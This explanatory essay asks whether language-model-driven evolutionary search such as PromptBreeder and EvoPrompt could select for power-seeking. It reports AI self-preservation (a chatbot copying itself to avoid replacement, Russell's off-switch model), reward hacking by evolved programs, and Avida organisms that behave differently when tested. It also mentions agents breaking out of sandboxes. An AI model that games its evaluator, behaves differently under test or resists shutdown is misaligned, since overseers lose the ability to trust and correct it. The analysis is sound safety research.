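# Evolutionary search driven by language models, from PromptBreeder to AlphaEvolve, and whether it selects for power-seeking

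## The claim that a drive for power comes from evolution

In evolutionary search, a computer program generates candidate solutions to a problem, scores each one automatically, keeps the best, and changes or combines those to make new candidates. Computer scientists have used this method for decades. Since 2022, some have used language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to make the changes and combinations. These models can rewrite an English sentence or a piece of code so that the result still makes sense. PromptBreeder, a Google DeepMind system from 2023, evolves prompts, the written instructions given to a language model. AlphaEvolve, from the same company in 2025, evolves whole files of code.

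Evolutionary search is a form of breeding, so these systems bear on an older dispute about whether advanced AI would try to gain power over people. Some researchers hold that it would not, because the urge to survive and dominate comes from natural selection, and engineers design AI systems instead of breeding them.

### Zador and LeCun's case

*Don't Fear the Terminator*, a short article published on Scientific American's blog network in September 2019, argues that a drive for power comes from evolution. Anthony Zador, a professor of neuroscience at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, wrote it to dispute the fear that a sufficiently intelligent machine would turn on people of its own accord. They accepted that AI carries other risks, such as new weapons and lost jobs.

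They define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal, so intelligence does not determine what the goal is. In animals, they argue, the goals came from natural selection. Intelligence spread because it helped animals survive and reproduce, and even simple organisms have instincts for both deep in their nervous systems. People confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in the history of primates, where clever individuals rose in the group and left more offspring. AI systems never went through natural selection, so on this view they have no survival instinct, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

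Zador and LeCun supported this with a comparison of intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while the males, who compete for mates, often fight. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance. They wrote that across such cases, dominance-seeking is associated more with testosterone than with intelligence. The comparison is good evidence that high intelligence can exist without a drive to dominate, but poor evidence that natural selection is the only possible source of that drive, because every animal in it is a product of natural selection.

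### The reply from instrumental convergence

Critics of the article mostly accept that intelligence and goals are separate. Their reply rests on instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals would all find survival and resources useful. (An agent, here, is a system that chooses actions in order to bring about a goal.)

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro gave an early version of this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), which describes "drives", or tendencies that would appear in sufficiently advanced AI of any design unless designers explicitly counteract them. The standard example is a robot whose goal is to play good chess. It can't play when it is switched off, so it has a reason to stay on. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) explains the other drives in the same way: resources may improve the robot's chess, copies of the robot can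 play more of it, better algorithms help, and a change of goal would mean less chess.

Omohundro's argument for a drive for power does not assume that a system evolved. In *AGI-08 Talk*, given in 2008, Omohundro (2009) applied it equally to systems made of neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms (an early kind of evolutionary search). By 2016, Omohundro was used to hearing several objections to the argument, including that it "only applies to evolved systems".

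The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its name and its usual wording. Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue survival, unchanged goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources, because these would raise an agent's chance of reaching its goal across a wide range of goals and situations. He largely agrees with Zador and LeCun. An intelligent alien, as a product of evolution, would probably care about food, injury and offspring, whereas an artificial mind need not care about any of these for its own sake. But even an agent that places no value on its own existence has a reason to survive if that would help it achieve a goal about the future.

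The thesis's argument that agents will seek to survive applies only to agents whose goals extend over time. Bostrom noted that agents without an easy way to gather resources, or with rivals of similar strength, may not find it worthwhile to acquire more. Even a small goal doesn't guarantee modest behaviour. An agent that has to make 32 paperclips could finish and then keep using resources to check its count, as long as the extra checks don't require it to give up anything it values.

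When LeCun posted the 2019 article on Facebook, the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied with a toy model, recorded in the transcript *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. The model is a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of an agent that moves between states by choosing actions and collects rewards. Russell's robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A human might switch it off first, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. If *p* is the chance that the human switches off the robot and the coffee is worth 1, a robot that ignores the button can expect a reward of 1 − *p*. A robot that presses it, without penalty, can expect 1. Pressing is therefore the better choice for any *p* above zero, even though the model includes no survival instinct.

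LeCun answered that designers would have to be remarkably foolish to leave out a safeguard. One is easy to add to the toy model. If pressing the button carries a penalty *c*, the robot can expect 1 − *c* from pressing and leaves the button alone whenever *c* is greater than *p*. Richard Mallah, another participant, replied that there are too many such caveats for designers to write down. Russell pointed to Facebook, which had once set its platform to maximise clicks and later had to change course. By then the two sides were arguing about whether people can specify safe objectives, and they hardly mentioned natural selection.

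LeCun made two further points that bear on evolution. He argued that drives derived from a goal are much weaker than hardwired ones, because otherwise solitary animals such as orangutans would show more domination. That is an empirical claim, and orangutans are weak evidence for it, since an animal that lives alone may have little to gain from dominating others. He also argued that the robot no longer has a reason to protect itself once the coffee has arrived. This agrees with Bostrom's condition about goals that extend over time, so how long a system's goals last matters to both sides.

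Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, agrees with Russell. He told Quanta Magazine for *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) that a sufficiently intelligent agent that can create subgoals will realise that it needs to survive in order to achieve the goals people gave it. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objected in the same article that people do not work like this, since someone who agrees to fetch a cup of coffee does not begin to accumulate the world's resources. The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo argued that only a system that has to maintain itself, as a living cell does, could care about surviving, and that such a system would put survival before any task. His objection does not apply to Russell's robot, which presses the button whether or not it cares about anything.

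Quanta Magazine also questioned the evidence. Hinton had told an audience in 2025 about a chatbot that copied itself to another server to avoid being replaced. The magazine traced the story to an experiment in which researchers had told the model to pursue a long-term goal at all costs and had planted an email explaining how it could copy itself. This setup seriously weakens the experiment as evidence that chatbots have their own will to live. The experiment is better evidence that a system with a long-term goal will treat its survival as a means to that goal, but it is still a weak test because the email told the model how to copy itself.

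The instrumental convergence thesis remains in dispute. Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, tested it with decision theory and found that even an agent with randomly chosen desires would lean towards preserving those desires and towards choices that leave less to chance. Arepo (2026), in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, considers the concept too vague to have predicted much. An essay from Human Progress argues that believers in the thesis model AI too closely on living things.

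LeCun has not changed his conclusion. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reported his reaction to a series of incidents, including one in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, another AI company. LeCun gave an engineering explanation that did not involve evolution. He said that the agents had done what people asked of them and blamed leaky sandboxes, the closed environments that should have contained them.

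### How a search loop selects

Instrumental convergence, if it holds at all, would hold even for a machine with no history of selection. Evolutionary search casts doubt on a separate factual premise, that AI systems have never been under selection.

Zador had already qualified that premise five weeks before the joint article. *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) compared animals with artificial neural networks, which learn when a training program adjusts their internal numbers to fit large sets of examples. Animals are born with much of their behaviour in place, so evolution has done for them a large part of what training does for a network. Zador suggested that "supervised evolution" would be about as accurate, or inaccurate, a name for this training as "supervised learning". This was an analogy, because ordinary training adjusts one network little by little, without the rivals and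 offspring that an evolutionary search loop has.

Suppose a researcher wants an instruction that helps a language model solve arithmetic word problems, and starts with three candidates. The scores in this example are invented.

| Candidate | Instruction | Correct answers out of 100 | What the loop does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Answer the question. | 52 | Keeps it |
| B | Work step by step, then answer. | 71 | Keeps it and makes new versions of it |
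| C | Answer in one word. | 40 | Drops it |

The evaluator, the code or model that judges each candidate, produces the scores. Here it is a short program that compares the model's answers with the correct ones. A and B stay in the archive, the stored set of past candidates from which the loop draws parents, and B's higher score makes it more likely to be chosen as a parent. The mutation operator then turns existing candidates into new ones. Here it is a language model asked to improve on B, and it returns candidate D: "List the quantities, work step by step, then check the answer." D gets 78 right and enters the archive, and the next round begins. After many rounds, most of the archive may be descendants of B that no person wrote.

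The biologist Richard Lewontin set out the conditions under which a process like this counts as evolution. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls this summary perhaps the most commonly cited one. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, named three:

- Variation: individuals in the population differ.
- Differences in reproduction: some kinds survive and reproduce at higher rates than others.
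- Heredity: parents that contribute more to later generations tend to have offspring that also contribute more.

The example meets all the conditions. The candidates differ, B has more offspring than A or C, and D does well partly because it keeps B's step-by-step method. Heredity is the condition most likely to fail in practice. If the language model rewrote parent prompts so freely that the offspring of good prompts did no better than the offspring of bad ones, the loop would amount to guessing many times and keeping the best guess.

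Lewontin stressed how general the conditions are. They specify no mechanism of inheritance and require no struggle over scarce resources. Even molecules can meet them. In experiments by Sol Spiegelman and colleagues, strands of RNA multiplied in a mixture of raw materials and a copying enzyme, with occasional copying errors. When the mixture contained a chemical that hinders copying, the original strand doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0 minutes. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute, so the mutant had no advantage. The RNA had no drive of any sort. Selection alone therefore does not produce a will to survive, and which traits spread depends on the surroundings.

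### Fitness, units and goals

In a search loop, a candidate's environment is mostly the evaluator. Fitness is the score, or the success at being copied, that decides which candidates have offspring. An animal has no score apart from survival and reproduction, but a prompt is copied because of its score, so a tendency towards self-preservation would help it only if it raised the number of correct answers. This is the strongest argument for Zador and LeCun's position once their premise about selection is rejected. It applies where people set the criteria and control the copying, as dog breeders do. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) contrasts such "breeder" settings with open "ecosystem" settings, which were the main worry of Dan Hendrycks in 2023 and of Müller, Steels and Szathmáry in *Reply to Boudry* (2026).

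The unit of selection is the thing that a process copies with changes and keeps or drops as a whole. Biologists have found selection acting at several levels at once, sometimes in opposite directions. Lewontin described a mutation in the fungus *Aspergillus* that spreads among the particles inside a cell while harming the fungus that carries it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* distinguishes the replicator, which makes copies of itself, from the interactor, which interacts as a whole with its environment and so determines which copies multiply. In the arithmetic example, the replicator is a sentence and the interactor is the language model that follows it during the test. Although the sentence has no aims, a model that follows it may behave as if it had aims. Systems built since 2022 have moved the unit of selection from sentences to functions, then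 to code files and whole agents.

The loop might produce a system with a persistent goal, which is an aim the system keeps pursuing across tasks and over time. Russell's robot lacks one if it pursues nothing beyond fetching the coffee. The loop might also produce a system with an acquisitive disposition, which is a tendency to gain resources, copies or control beyond what the set task needs. Suppose that the loop produces a candidate E, "Solve the problem five times and give the most common answer", which scores 81 and uses about five times as much computing. The loop keeps E because the evaluator counts correct answers and doesn't measure computing. E is not acquisitive, since the extra computing goes into the problem at hand. A program that seized computing time it had no use for, or copied itself to other machines during an arithmetic test, would be acquisitive.

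A system can acquire more than it needs without having lasting goals, and it can have lasting goals without acquiring more than it needs. A program might take extra memory on every run without having any goal that outlasts the run, while an assistant that manages someone's calendar for years might never take more than it needs. The distinction matters because defenders of the evolutionary argument can still grant that AI developers now use selection, but add that the loop selects prompts and programs for their scores on set tasks, and that a prompt or a program is not an agent with lasting goals. Selecting prompts and programs would keep acquisitive dispositions out of what the loop produces only if acquiring more than the task needs never raised a candidate's score, and if the system that finally runs the winning prompt or program had no goal that made such acquisition useful.

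## Programs under selection before language models, 1990 to 2020

Researchers put programs under selection decades before language models could rewrite them. Their results bear on whether taking more than its task needs can help a program multiply. Some of these programs had fewer than a hundred instructions, and nobody thought they had goals, so their behaviour is good evidence of what selection can do by itself.

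The experiments differ in what copies the programs. In one approach, which *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) compares to horse breeding, a search loop copies them, guided by a fitness function, the researcher's rule for scoring. In the other, programs copy themselves without being scored, and those that get enough memory and processor time leave more descendants. These are early forms of the breeder and ecosystem settings, respectively.

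### Tierra and the evolution of parasites

The best-known system of self-copying programs is Tierra, which the biologist Thomas Ray wrote in 1990. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes it as a simulated computer with memory for 60,000 instructions. Ray used a simulated computer partly for safety, because programs evolving in the machine code of real computers might have become viruses that were hard to eradicate. Tierra's programs were only data to the computer that ran the simulation.

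Ray wrote the first program, the ancestor, by hand. It had 80 instructions and did nothing except copy itself. It located the markers at its beginning and end, subtracted their addresses to find its length, and reserved a block of memory that long. Its copy procedure then filled the block one instruction at a time, and the ancestor released the copy as a separate program with its own simulated processor.

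Tierra's operating system supplied the other conditions for evolution. Its "slicer" gave each program a short turn to run, and its "reaper" deleted programs once memory was about 80% full, starting with those that were old or had made many errors. The system also flipped bits at random, about one for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, so some offspring differed from their parents.

Two further features made parasites possible. A program could write only to its own memory, but it could run its neighbours' instructions. Programs also found code by pattern instead of by address. To call its copy procedure, the ancestor gave the pattern 0011, and the system searched outwards for the nearest complementary pattern, 1100, which marked the start of the procedure. The pattern 1110 marked the end of the program.

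A single flipped bit could create a parasite by changing the copy procedure's marker from 1100 to 1110. The changed marker matched the one for the program's end, so the program measured its length as 45 and copied only its first 45 instructions. Its offspring had no copy procedure and could not reproduce alone. But when one of these parasites searched for 1100, the search continued into neighbouring programs. If a complete program was close enough, the parasite ran that program's copy procedure to copy itself.

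Parasites had less code to copy than the ancestor, which gave them an advantage wherever Tierra favoured small programs. They lost this advantage when complete programs became scarce and their searches began to fail. The errors moved them up the reaper's queue, and the hosts recovered. The two populations rose and fell in cycles, like predators and prey.

Resistant hosts then appeared among programs of 79 instructions. When Ray placed a 45-instruction parasite between two of these hosts, it reproduced a little and soon died out, whereas it survived indefinitely alongside the ancestor. A 51-instruction parasite later overcame the resistance, though Ray had not identified how.

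Hyperparasites exploited parasites that ran their copy procedure. Ray examined one hyperparasite that differed from the ancestor by 19 instructions. When a parasite ran this hyperparasite's copy procedure, the procedure jumped to the hyperparasite's own reproduction code instead of returning control. That code loaded the hyperparasite's location and length into the parasite's processor, which then made copies of the hyperparasite. The parasites went extinct. Programs then evolved that could reproduce only next to similar neighbours. Later, 27-instruction cheats evolved that captured control as it passed between those neighbours.

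A hyperparasite takes processor time from other programs and uses it to make more hyperparasites. This would be acquisitive behaviour, except that Tierra sets no task whose needs a program could exceed. A program from a run of fifteen billion instructions is a clearer case of taking too much. Its code was 36 instructions long, but it reserved enough memory for 72 instructions for each offspring. In that run the slicer gave longer turns to programs that held more memory, so the unused half doubled the program's share of processor time. Where the rules favoured small programs, programs evolved to be smaller. The University of Delaware's magazine, Messenger, reported that the smallest had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times faster than the ancestor.

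Tierra is strong evidence that when fitness means copying, selection can add ways of taking resources from others, even in code with no goals. It is not evidence that selection creates a drive to reproduce, because Ray wrote copying into the ancestor program. These parasites could evolve only because Tierra let programs run each other's code.

Ray thought that evolution was more creative when each program's fitness depended on its neighbours, which were also evolving, than when it depended on a fixed score. He also quoted the theorist Peter Cariani's warning that devices with evolving standards of success would not be useful to people, because their standards might diverge from ours.

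### Genetic programming and its loopholes

Genetic programming is evolutionary search in which the candidates are programs, so the researcher still sets the standard of success. The search loop changes high-scoring programs at random or replaces parts of one with parts of another. Most of these changes make the program worse, so progress depends on trying many. The programs don't need code for copying themselves because the loop produces each new version.

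GenProg uses evolutionary search to repair faulty software. Its fitness function counts how many tests a program passes. Lehman and colleagues report that MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried it on a program that sometimes failed to sort lists of numbers. The tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, and it passed because an empty list has nothing out of order.

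In another experiment, the fitness function compared each program's output with correct answers stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly received perfect scores although they were still plainly broken. One of them had deleted the answer files, and without those files the function gave every program full marks. The deletion therefore gave the program no advantage over its rivals. It is better explained as a random change that happened to break the test than as a strategy, refined by selection, for attacking the evaluator.

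AI researchers now call such results reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the evaluator instead of doing the intended task. Lehman and colleagues thought it was probably the most common way digital evolution surprises researchers. Their collection can't show how often it happens, because they chose the stories from 90 submissions for being surprising. In the GenProg cases, researchers eventually got working repairs by correcting the fitness function or forbidding certain behaviour.

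Neither of these programs gathered memory or made copies of itself, because doing so would not have raised its score. But a fixed score does not always rule out behaviour that affects other programs' resources. In a 1997 class at the University of Texas at Austin, students entered programs in a five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe tournament on an unlimited board. The score counted wins, and one entry, an evolved neural network, won many games by making a move extremely far away. Its opponents enlarged their record of the board to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed.

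In genetic programming, programs also fill up over the generations with junk code, which does nothing. This problem is known as bloat, and researchers traced it to the way the loop makes offspring. If most of a program is junk, a random change will probably alter only junk, so the offspring are likely to work as well as their parent. Junk therefore spreads without improving any program's score, and it can use so much memory and computing that the search slows drastically.

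Bloat weakens the claim that a fixed score selects only for the score. Selection also favours whatever helps a program's offspring keep that score, which here meant using more resources than the task needed. This strictly meets the definition of acquisitive, but it is a very mild case, because a bloated program does nothing to obtain more memory and does not use the extra memory it has.

### Ofria's test in Avida

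Charles Ofria, Chris Adami and Titus Brown began developing Avida in 1993, inspired by Tierra. Its programs, which researchers call digital organisms, copy themselves and compete. Those that perform calculations set by researchers run faster and so reproduce faster. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which Ofria tried to limit the rate of reproduction.

Ofria was studying how organisms cope with high mutation rates. A lineage could do well because mutations rarely broke its code, or because it performed tasks that sped up its copying. Ofria wanted to study the first effect without the second, so he tried to block every mutation that made an organism reproduce faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, measured the mutant's rate of reproduction in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent.

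Reproduction rates held steady at first, as Ofria expected, but then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, the numbers on which organisms perform their calculations. Some organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and then reproduced quickly in the main population.

Lehman and colleagues compare this to playing dead in front of a predator, but the mutants did not need to be aware of being tested. The system deleted mutants that copied themselves quickly in the test, but kept those whose code happened to stall on the test's inputs. The survivors still reproduced faster in the main population, so their descendants took over. Ofria's filter was meant to remove fast copying but instead selected for fast copying that the test could not detect.

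Ofria then gave the test the same random mix of inputs that organisms met in the main population. That helped, but reproduction rates still crept up, because organisms evolved to use the randomness of the inputs to perform the rewarded tasks only some of the time. One that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of looking slow during its test, and if it survived it could reproduce faster afterwards. Ofria finally solved the problem without a separate test, by tracking reproduction rates along each line of descent and removing, as the experiment ran, any organism that would have reproduced faster than its ancestors.

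This is one researcher's account of one experiment, so it provides little evidence of how often such behaviour evolves. It does show that selection can make code behave differently when tested, even if the code has no goal or intention to deceive. The organisms evolved to copy themselves quickly because, under Avida's rules, faster copiers left more descendants.

### Task rewards and self-copying in random soups

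Ray and the designers of Avida started with programs that could already copy themselves. Later experiments began with random code, often called a soup. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues at Google reported in *Computational Life* (2024) that self-copying programs tend to arise when random programs run together and alter one another, even though nothing scores them. John Koza had earlier found self-copying programs by random search in genetic programming and then evolved them further, according to *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025).

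The first self-copier may arise largely without selection. *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026) compared a soup of interacting programs with simple random sampling in a minimal programming language. The soup went through about 5 million programs, on average, before a self-copier appeared. Random sampling needed about 29 million when every byte was equally likely, but only about 94,000 with a better-chosen mix of bytes. Interaction was still necessary for a self-copier to take over, because it had to write itself over other programs.

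Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, added tasks to such a soup. They filled 32 grids with a total of 524,288 random programs, each 32 bytes long, and gave the programs in each grid a formula to calculate, such as 2*n* or *n*² + *n*. A program that got the formula right on three test inputs had up to a 100% chance of running with a partner, compared with 30% for one that failed. The two programs ran as a single piece of code, which might copy one over the other. Solving the task therefore gave a program more opportunities to copy itself, but the program still had to do the copying.

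The first self-copiers to spread used a chain of instructions that filled all 32 bytes, leaving no room for calculation. As they displaced programs that could calculate, the number of solved tasks fell. Later a more compact type took over. It used a built-in instruction that copies a whole block of memory and needed only a few bytes. The number of solved tasks then recovered and grew.

Task rewards sped up this change. Compact copiers also took over in runs without tasks, because mutations broke them less often, but they took longer. When Cicala and colleagues disabled the block-copy instruction and two close relatives, another compact method evolved. It took over consistently in runs with task rewards, but its takeover was still incomplete after ten million rounds in runs without them. The comparison is fairly convincing because programs in the runs without tasks always got to interact,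 which gave them more opportunities to copy themselves, yet they still changed more slowly.

Programs that behaved differently under test appeared here too. Cicala and colleagues made a successful program less likely to interact the more steps it took to solve its task. One of the processor's registers, or storage slots, always held zero when programs met, but during the test it held the task's input, which was usually not zero. In a minority of runs, programs evolved to use this difference to stop early during the test. Some skipped their copying code during the test and ran it only when they met another program. They gained by saving steps, since anything they copied during the test was thrown away. Ofria's organisms, by contrast, had stopped copying under test because his system deleted fast copiers.

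Populations were more likely to solve hard tasks when easier ones were also rewarded. When Cicala and colleagues gave the whole population a single task, they got solutions to at most 15 of the easiest formulas. They did far better with 32 different tasks and a 5% chance that a program's partner came from anywhere in the population, because solutions to easy formulas could spread and become starting points for harder ones. Richard Lenski and colleagues had found a similar result in 2003 using Avida. EQU, an operation that checks whether two numbers are equal, evolved in about half of their populations. According to *The artificial life lesson*, a software company's newsletter, EQU never evolved when it was the only operation rewarded.

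Cicala and colleagues also ran a version in which the surrounding software did the copying, as it does in genetic programming. Programs could then use all 32 bytes for calculation, and their offspring were exact copies apart from the set mutations. On formulas with squares, this version succeeded in more than 96% of runs on average, compared with roughly 50 to 60% when programs had to copy themselves. On formulas with cubes, it succeeded in 21 to 31% of runs, compared with 4 to 7%. So developers who only want tasks solved have a practical reason, apart from safety, to let the surrounding software do the copying.

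## Language models that mutate prompts: EvoPrompt and PromptBreeder, 2022 to 2023

In genetic programming, software has to change programs as well as copy them. Producing the changes was the weak point for decades, because most random changes do harm. *Evolutionary Machine Learning and Games* (2023) explains that editing code one character at a time creates too many possible changes to search, so most systems add or swap larger pieces, such as an if/else statement. This keeps the code valid, but someone has to choose the pieces in advance. Prompts have a similar problem, since changing words independently soon turns a sentence into nonsense.

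### Edits that make sense

*Evolution through Large Models* (Lehman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) used a language model to change programs. The model was trained on code edits that programmers had saved on GitHub, each with a short message describing the edit. To mutate a program, the search loop gives the model the program and a message such as "Small change to make_walker function", and the model predicts the edit.

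Lehman and colleagues compared mutation by a language model with random mutation on a function called 4-Parity, which adds up four bits and returns the remainder after division by two. They put up to five bugs into the function and gave each method a single step to repair it. The success rate of random mutation fell exponentially as the number of bugs increased, and with five bugs it failed in all 100,000 attempts. The language model could still fix all five at once. The test favours the model, because 4-Parity is a standard exercise and the training data probably contained similar code. In a second experiment, they started with one mediocre program for a simulated walking robot, a kind of program that was not in the model's training data, and the evolutionary loop produced hundreds of thousands of working programs from it.

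A language model can also produce offspring without any instruction. In *Language Model Crossover*, Meyerson, Nelson and colleagues (2023) listed several parents in a prompt, one per line, and treated the next lines the model wrote as their offspring. Evolution requires heredity, which careless rewriting would break, so they tested whether the offspring resembled their parents. Strings of mostly ones produced offspring closer to all ones than to all zeros, and the reverse held for strings of mostly zeros.

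The method did not always beat random changes. On the simple task of evolving a string of ten ones, it reached the target in 16 of 20 runs, while ordinary crossover (combining two parents) with random mutation reached it in all 20. Any change to such a string leaves a valid string, so a model's knowledge of language and code adds little.

Meyerson and colleagues also evolved formulas to fit a set of data, and the formulas improved without accumulating useless terms, so evolved programs do not always bloat. They credited the model's training on formulas written by people, who prefer compact ones. Their set-up also limited the length of the text the model could process, so very long formulas could not produce offspring.

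The training that makes a model's edits sensible can also make them repetitive. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) took programs that steer an agent around a grid and mutated them 300 times in a row, accepting every valid change so that there was no selection. They measured variety by counting distinct "skeletons", which are program structures without details such as which way to turn. Ordinary random mutation produced about 143 skeletons per run. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, tried with 50 wordings of the instruction, typically produced about 10.

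The wording of the instruction made a large difference. Asking for "a small mutation" produced 1.7 skeletons on average, while asking for "exploratory modifications" produced 140. Some models, notably GPT-5 Mini with reasoning switched on, kept exploring regardless of the wording. However, Gurkan and colleagues ran each combination of model and wording only once. They also used one small programming language, and richer languages may give different results.

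These runs matter for the dispute about power-seeking because they separate variation from selection. A trait could be common among evolved prompts simply because the model often writes it, even if it never raised a score. An acquisitive trait could therefore enter a search loop from the model's training data, and might be present even if the evaluator does not reward it.

### EvoPrompt's two algorithms

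Language models soon became popular as mutation operators. A table by Meyerson and colleagues lists one such paper from 2022 and thirteen from 2023, including FunSearch, which evolves short programs. Several of the others evolve text.

*EvoPrompt* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2023) adapts two established evolutionary algorithms to prompts. Both versions start with a population of ten prompts, some written by people for the task and the rest variations on those, and run for ten rounds. GPT-3.5 mutates the prompts by following instructions that never change.

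The first version is a genetic algorithm:

1. Score each prompt on a development set, a collection of examples with known answers.
2. Choose two parents at random, with better prompts more likely to be chosen. If prompt *i* scores *s*ᵢ, its chance is *s*ᵢ divided by the sum of all the scores.
3. Ask the model to combine the parents into one prompt and then to mutate the result.
4. After producing ten new prompts, keep the best ten of the old and new together.

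The second version imitates differential evolution, an algorithm designed for lists of numbers. For each list *x*, that algorithm takes three others and calculates *y* = *a* + *F*(*b* − *c*), where *F* sets the size of the change. It then mixes *x* with *y* and keeps the mixture if it scores higher than *x*. EvoPrompt does the same with words:

1. Take two prompts at random and ask the model where they differ (*b* − *c*).
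2. Ask it to mutate only the parts that differ (*F*).
3. Work the mutated parts into the best prompt found so far (*a*).
4. Cross the result with the prompt *x* whose turn it is, and keep whichever of *x* and the new prompt scores higher.

The second step is based on the idea that wording shared by two surviving prompts is probably useful and should stay. In one test of sorting subjective sentences from objective ones, accuracy dropped from about 76% to 70% when the model could mutate everything.

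EvoPrompt uses most of its language model calls to score prompts. With ten prompts, ten rounds and 200 development examples, it makes 10 × 10 × 201 = 20,100 calls, and only 100 of them generate a new prompt.

Guo and colleagues tested EvoPrompt on 31 datasets, seven of which involved classifying text with Alpaca, a small open model. The table shows percentage accuracy on four of those seven and the average across all seven. APE (Automatic Prompt Engineer) is an earlier system that has a language model write many prompts and keeps the best.

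| Task | Prompt written by people | APE | EvoPrompt, genetic | EvoPrompt, differential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer reviews, positive or negative | 91.4 | 91.1 | 91.3 | 91.4 |
| Film reviews, five grades | 42.9 | 46.3 | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Type of question | 50.6 | 58.7 | 64.0 | 63.7 |
| Subjective or objective | 49.8 | 64.2 | 70.6 | 75.6 |
| Average of all seven | 71.1 | 73.8 | 76.3 | 77.1 |

Evolution helped most where the human prompt was poor, and did not help on customer reviews, where the human prompt was already good. EvoPrompt also did best on two datasets that tested summarising and simplifying text. The remaining 22 datasets were difficult reasoning tasks for GPT-3.5. On these, the differential version scored on average 3.5 points higher than the prompt "Let's think step by step", and the genetic version 2.5 points higher. These gains are less certain, because they come from single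 runs and EvoPrompt scored candidate prompts on 50 examples from the test set.

Favouring high-scoring prompts as parents had little effect. On two tasks, the genetic version averaged 48.2 when it did this and 47.5 when it chose parents at random. This is largely because the formula gives prompts with similar scores similar chances of being chosen. If ten prompts have evenly spaced scores from 45 to 50, the best has a 10.5% chance and the worst 9.5%. Even with random parents, selection was strong because only the best ten prompts survived each round.

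The highest-scoring prompts were often oddly worded. Alpaca graded film reviews most accurately with a prompt that began "Have your friend evaluate the movie they had just seen", although no friend was involved in the task.

### PromptBreeder's units and operators

In EvoPrompt, the instructions for changing prompts stay fixed. *Promptbreeder* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2023) evolves these instructions too. It was a response to a problem found by the developers of APE, whose prompts improved little after the third round of selection.

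PromptBreeder's unit of selection usually contains two task-prompts, which are instructions for answering a question, and one mutation-prompt, which is an instruction for rewriting a task-prompt. The model receives the question with the first task-prompt and writes some working. It then receives that working with the second task-prompt and writes the answer. In the "few-shot" version, a unit also includes a few worked examples that led to correct answers.

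Two formulas describe the main changes. A new task-prompt is

*P*′ = LLM(*M* + *P*),

where *P* is the old task-prompt, *M* is the mutation-prompt, and the plus sign means placing one text after the other. LLM stands for the language model's output. A new mutation-prompt is

*M*′ = LLM(*H* + *M*),

where *H* is a fixed "hyper-mutation" prompt: "Please summarize and improve the following instruction:". An example of *M* is "Make a variant of the prompt."

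To create the first population, PromptBreeder combines a short description of the problem with a random mutation-prompt and a random "thinking style", such as "Let's think step by step", both drawn from lists that people supplied. One of the mutation-prompts is a question about how to help someone cheat on the instruction.

Fernando and colleagues count nine mutation operators in PromptBreeder, in five classes, but describe ten. The last two in the table run in addition to the others. The final column shows how often the offspring scored higher than its parent on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems.

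| Class | Operator | What the loop does | Offspring better than parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct mutation | Zero-order | Asks for a fresh hint about the problem, ignoring existing prompts | 12% for the class |
| | First-order | Applies the unit's mutation-prompt to its task-prompt | |
| Estimation of distribution | Basic | Asks the model to continue a list of the population's task-prompts | 10.7% |
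| | Rank and index | Does the same with the list in order of score | 12.7% |
| | Lineage | Asks the model to continue a list of the best past prompts in the unit's ancestry | 26% |
| Hyper-mutation | Zero-order | Writes a new mutation-prompt from the problem description and a thinking style, then applies it | 42% |
| | First-order | Rewrites the mutation-prompt using *H*, then applies it | 23% |
| Lamarckian | Working to prompt | Shows correct working and asks what the instruction must have been | 6.3% |
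| Crossover and shuffling | Crossover | Replaces a task-prompt with one from another unit, with a 10% chance | Not given |
| | Context shuffling | Replaces worked examples in the few-shot version | Not given |

The Lamarckian operator is named after Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who theorized that offspring inherit traits their parents acquire during life. Similarly, the operator shapes the next prompt with something the model produced while using the previous one.

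The rank-and-index operator lists the prompts from worst to best but deliberately labels them as running from best to worst. With the correct label, the model tended to produce near-copies of the last prompt on the list.

The percentages are better for comparing operators than for counting real improvements. PromptBreeder scores a unit on a random batch of 100 questions. If a unit's long-run accuracy is 80%, luck typically moves its score by about four points. If parent and offspring are scored on different batches, an offspring exactly as good as its parent will score higher nearly half the time.

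### How fast a better unit can spread

The loop selects by binary tournament. It picks two units, compares their scores, and overwrites the loser with a mutated copy of the winner. Fernando and colleagues typically ran 20 to 30 generations with a population of 50 units, which they paired at random for 25 contests per generation.

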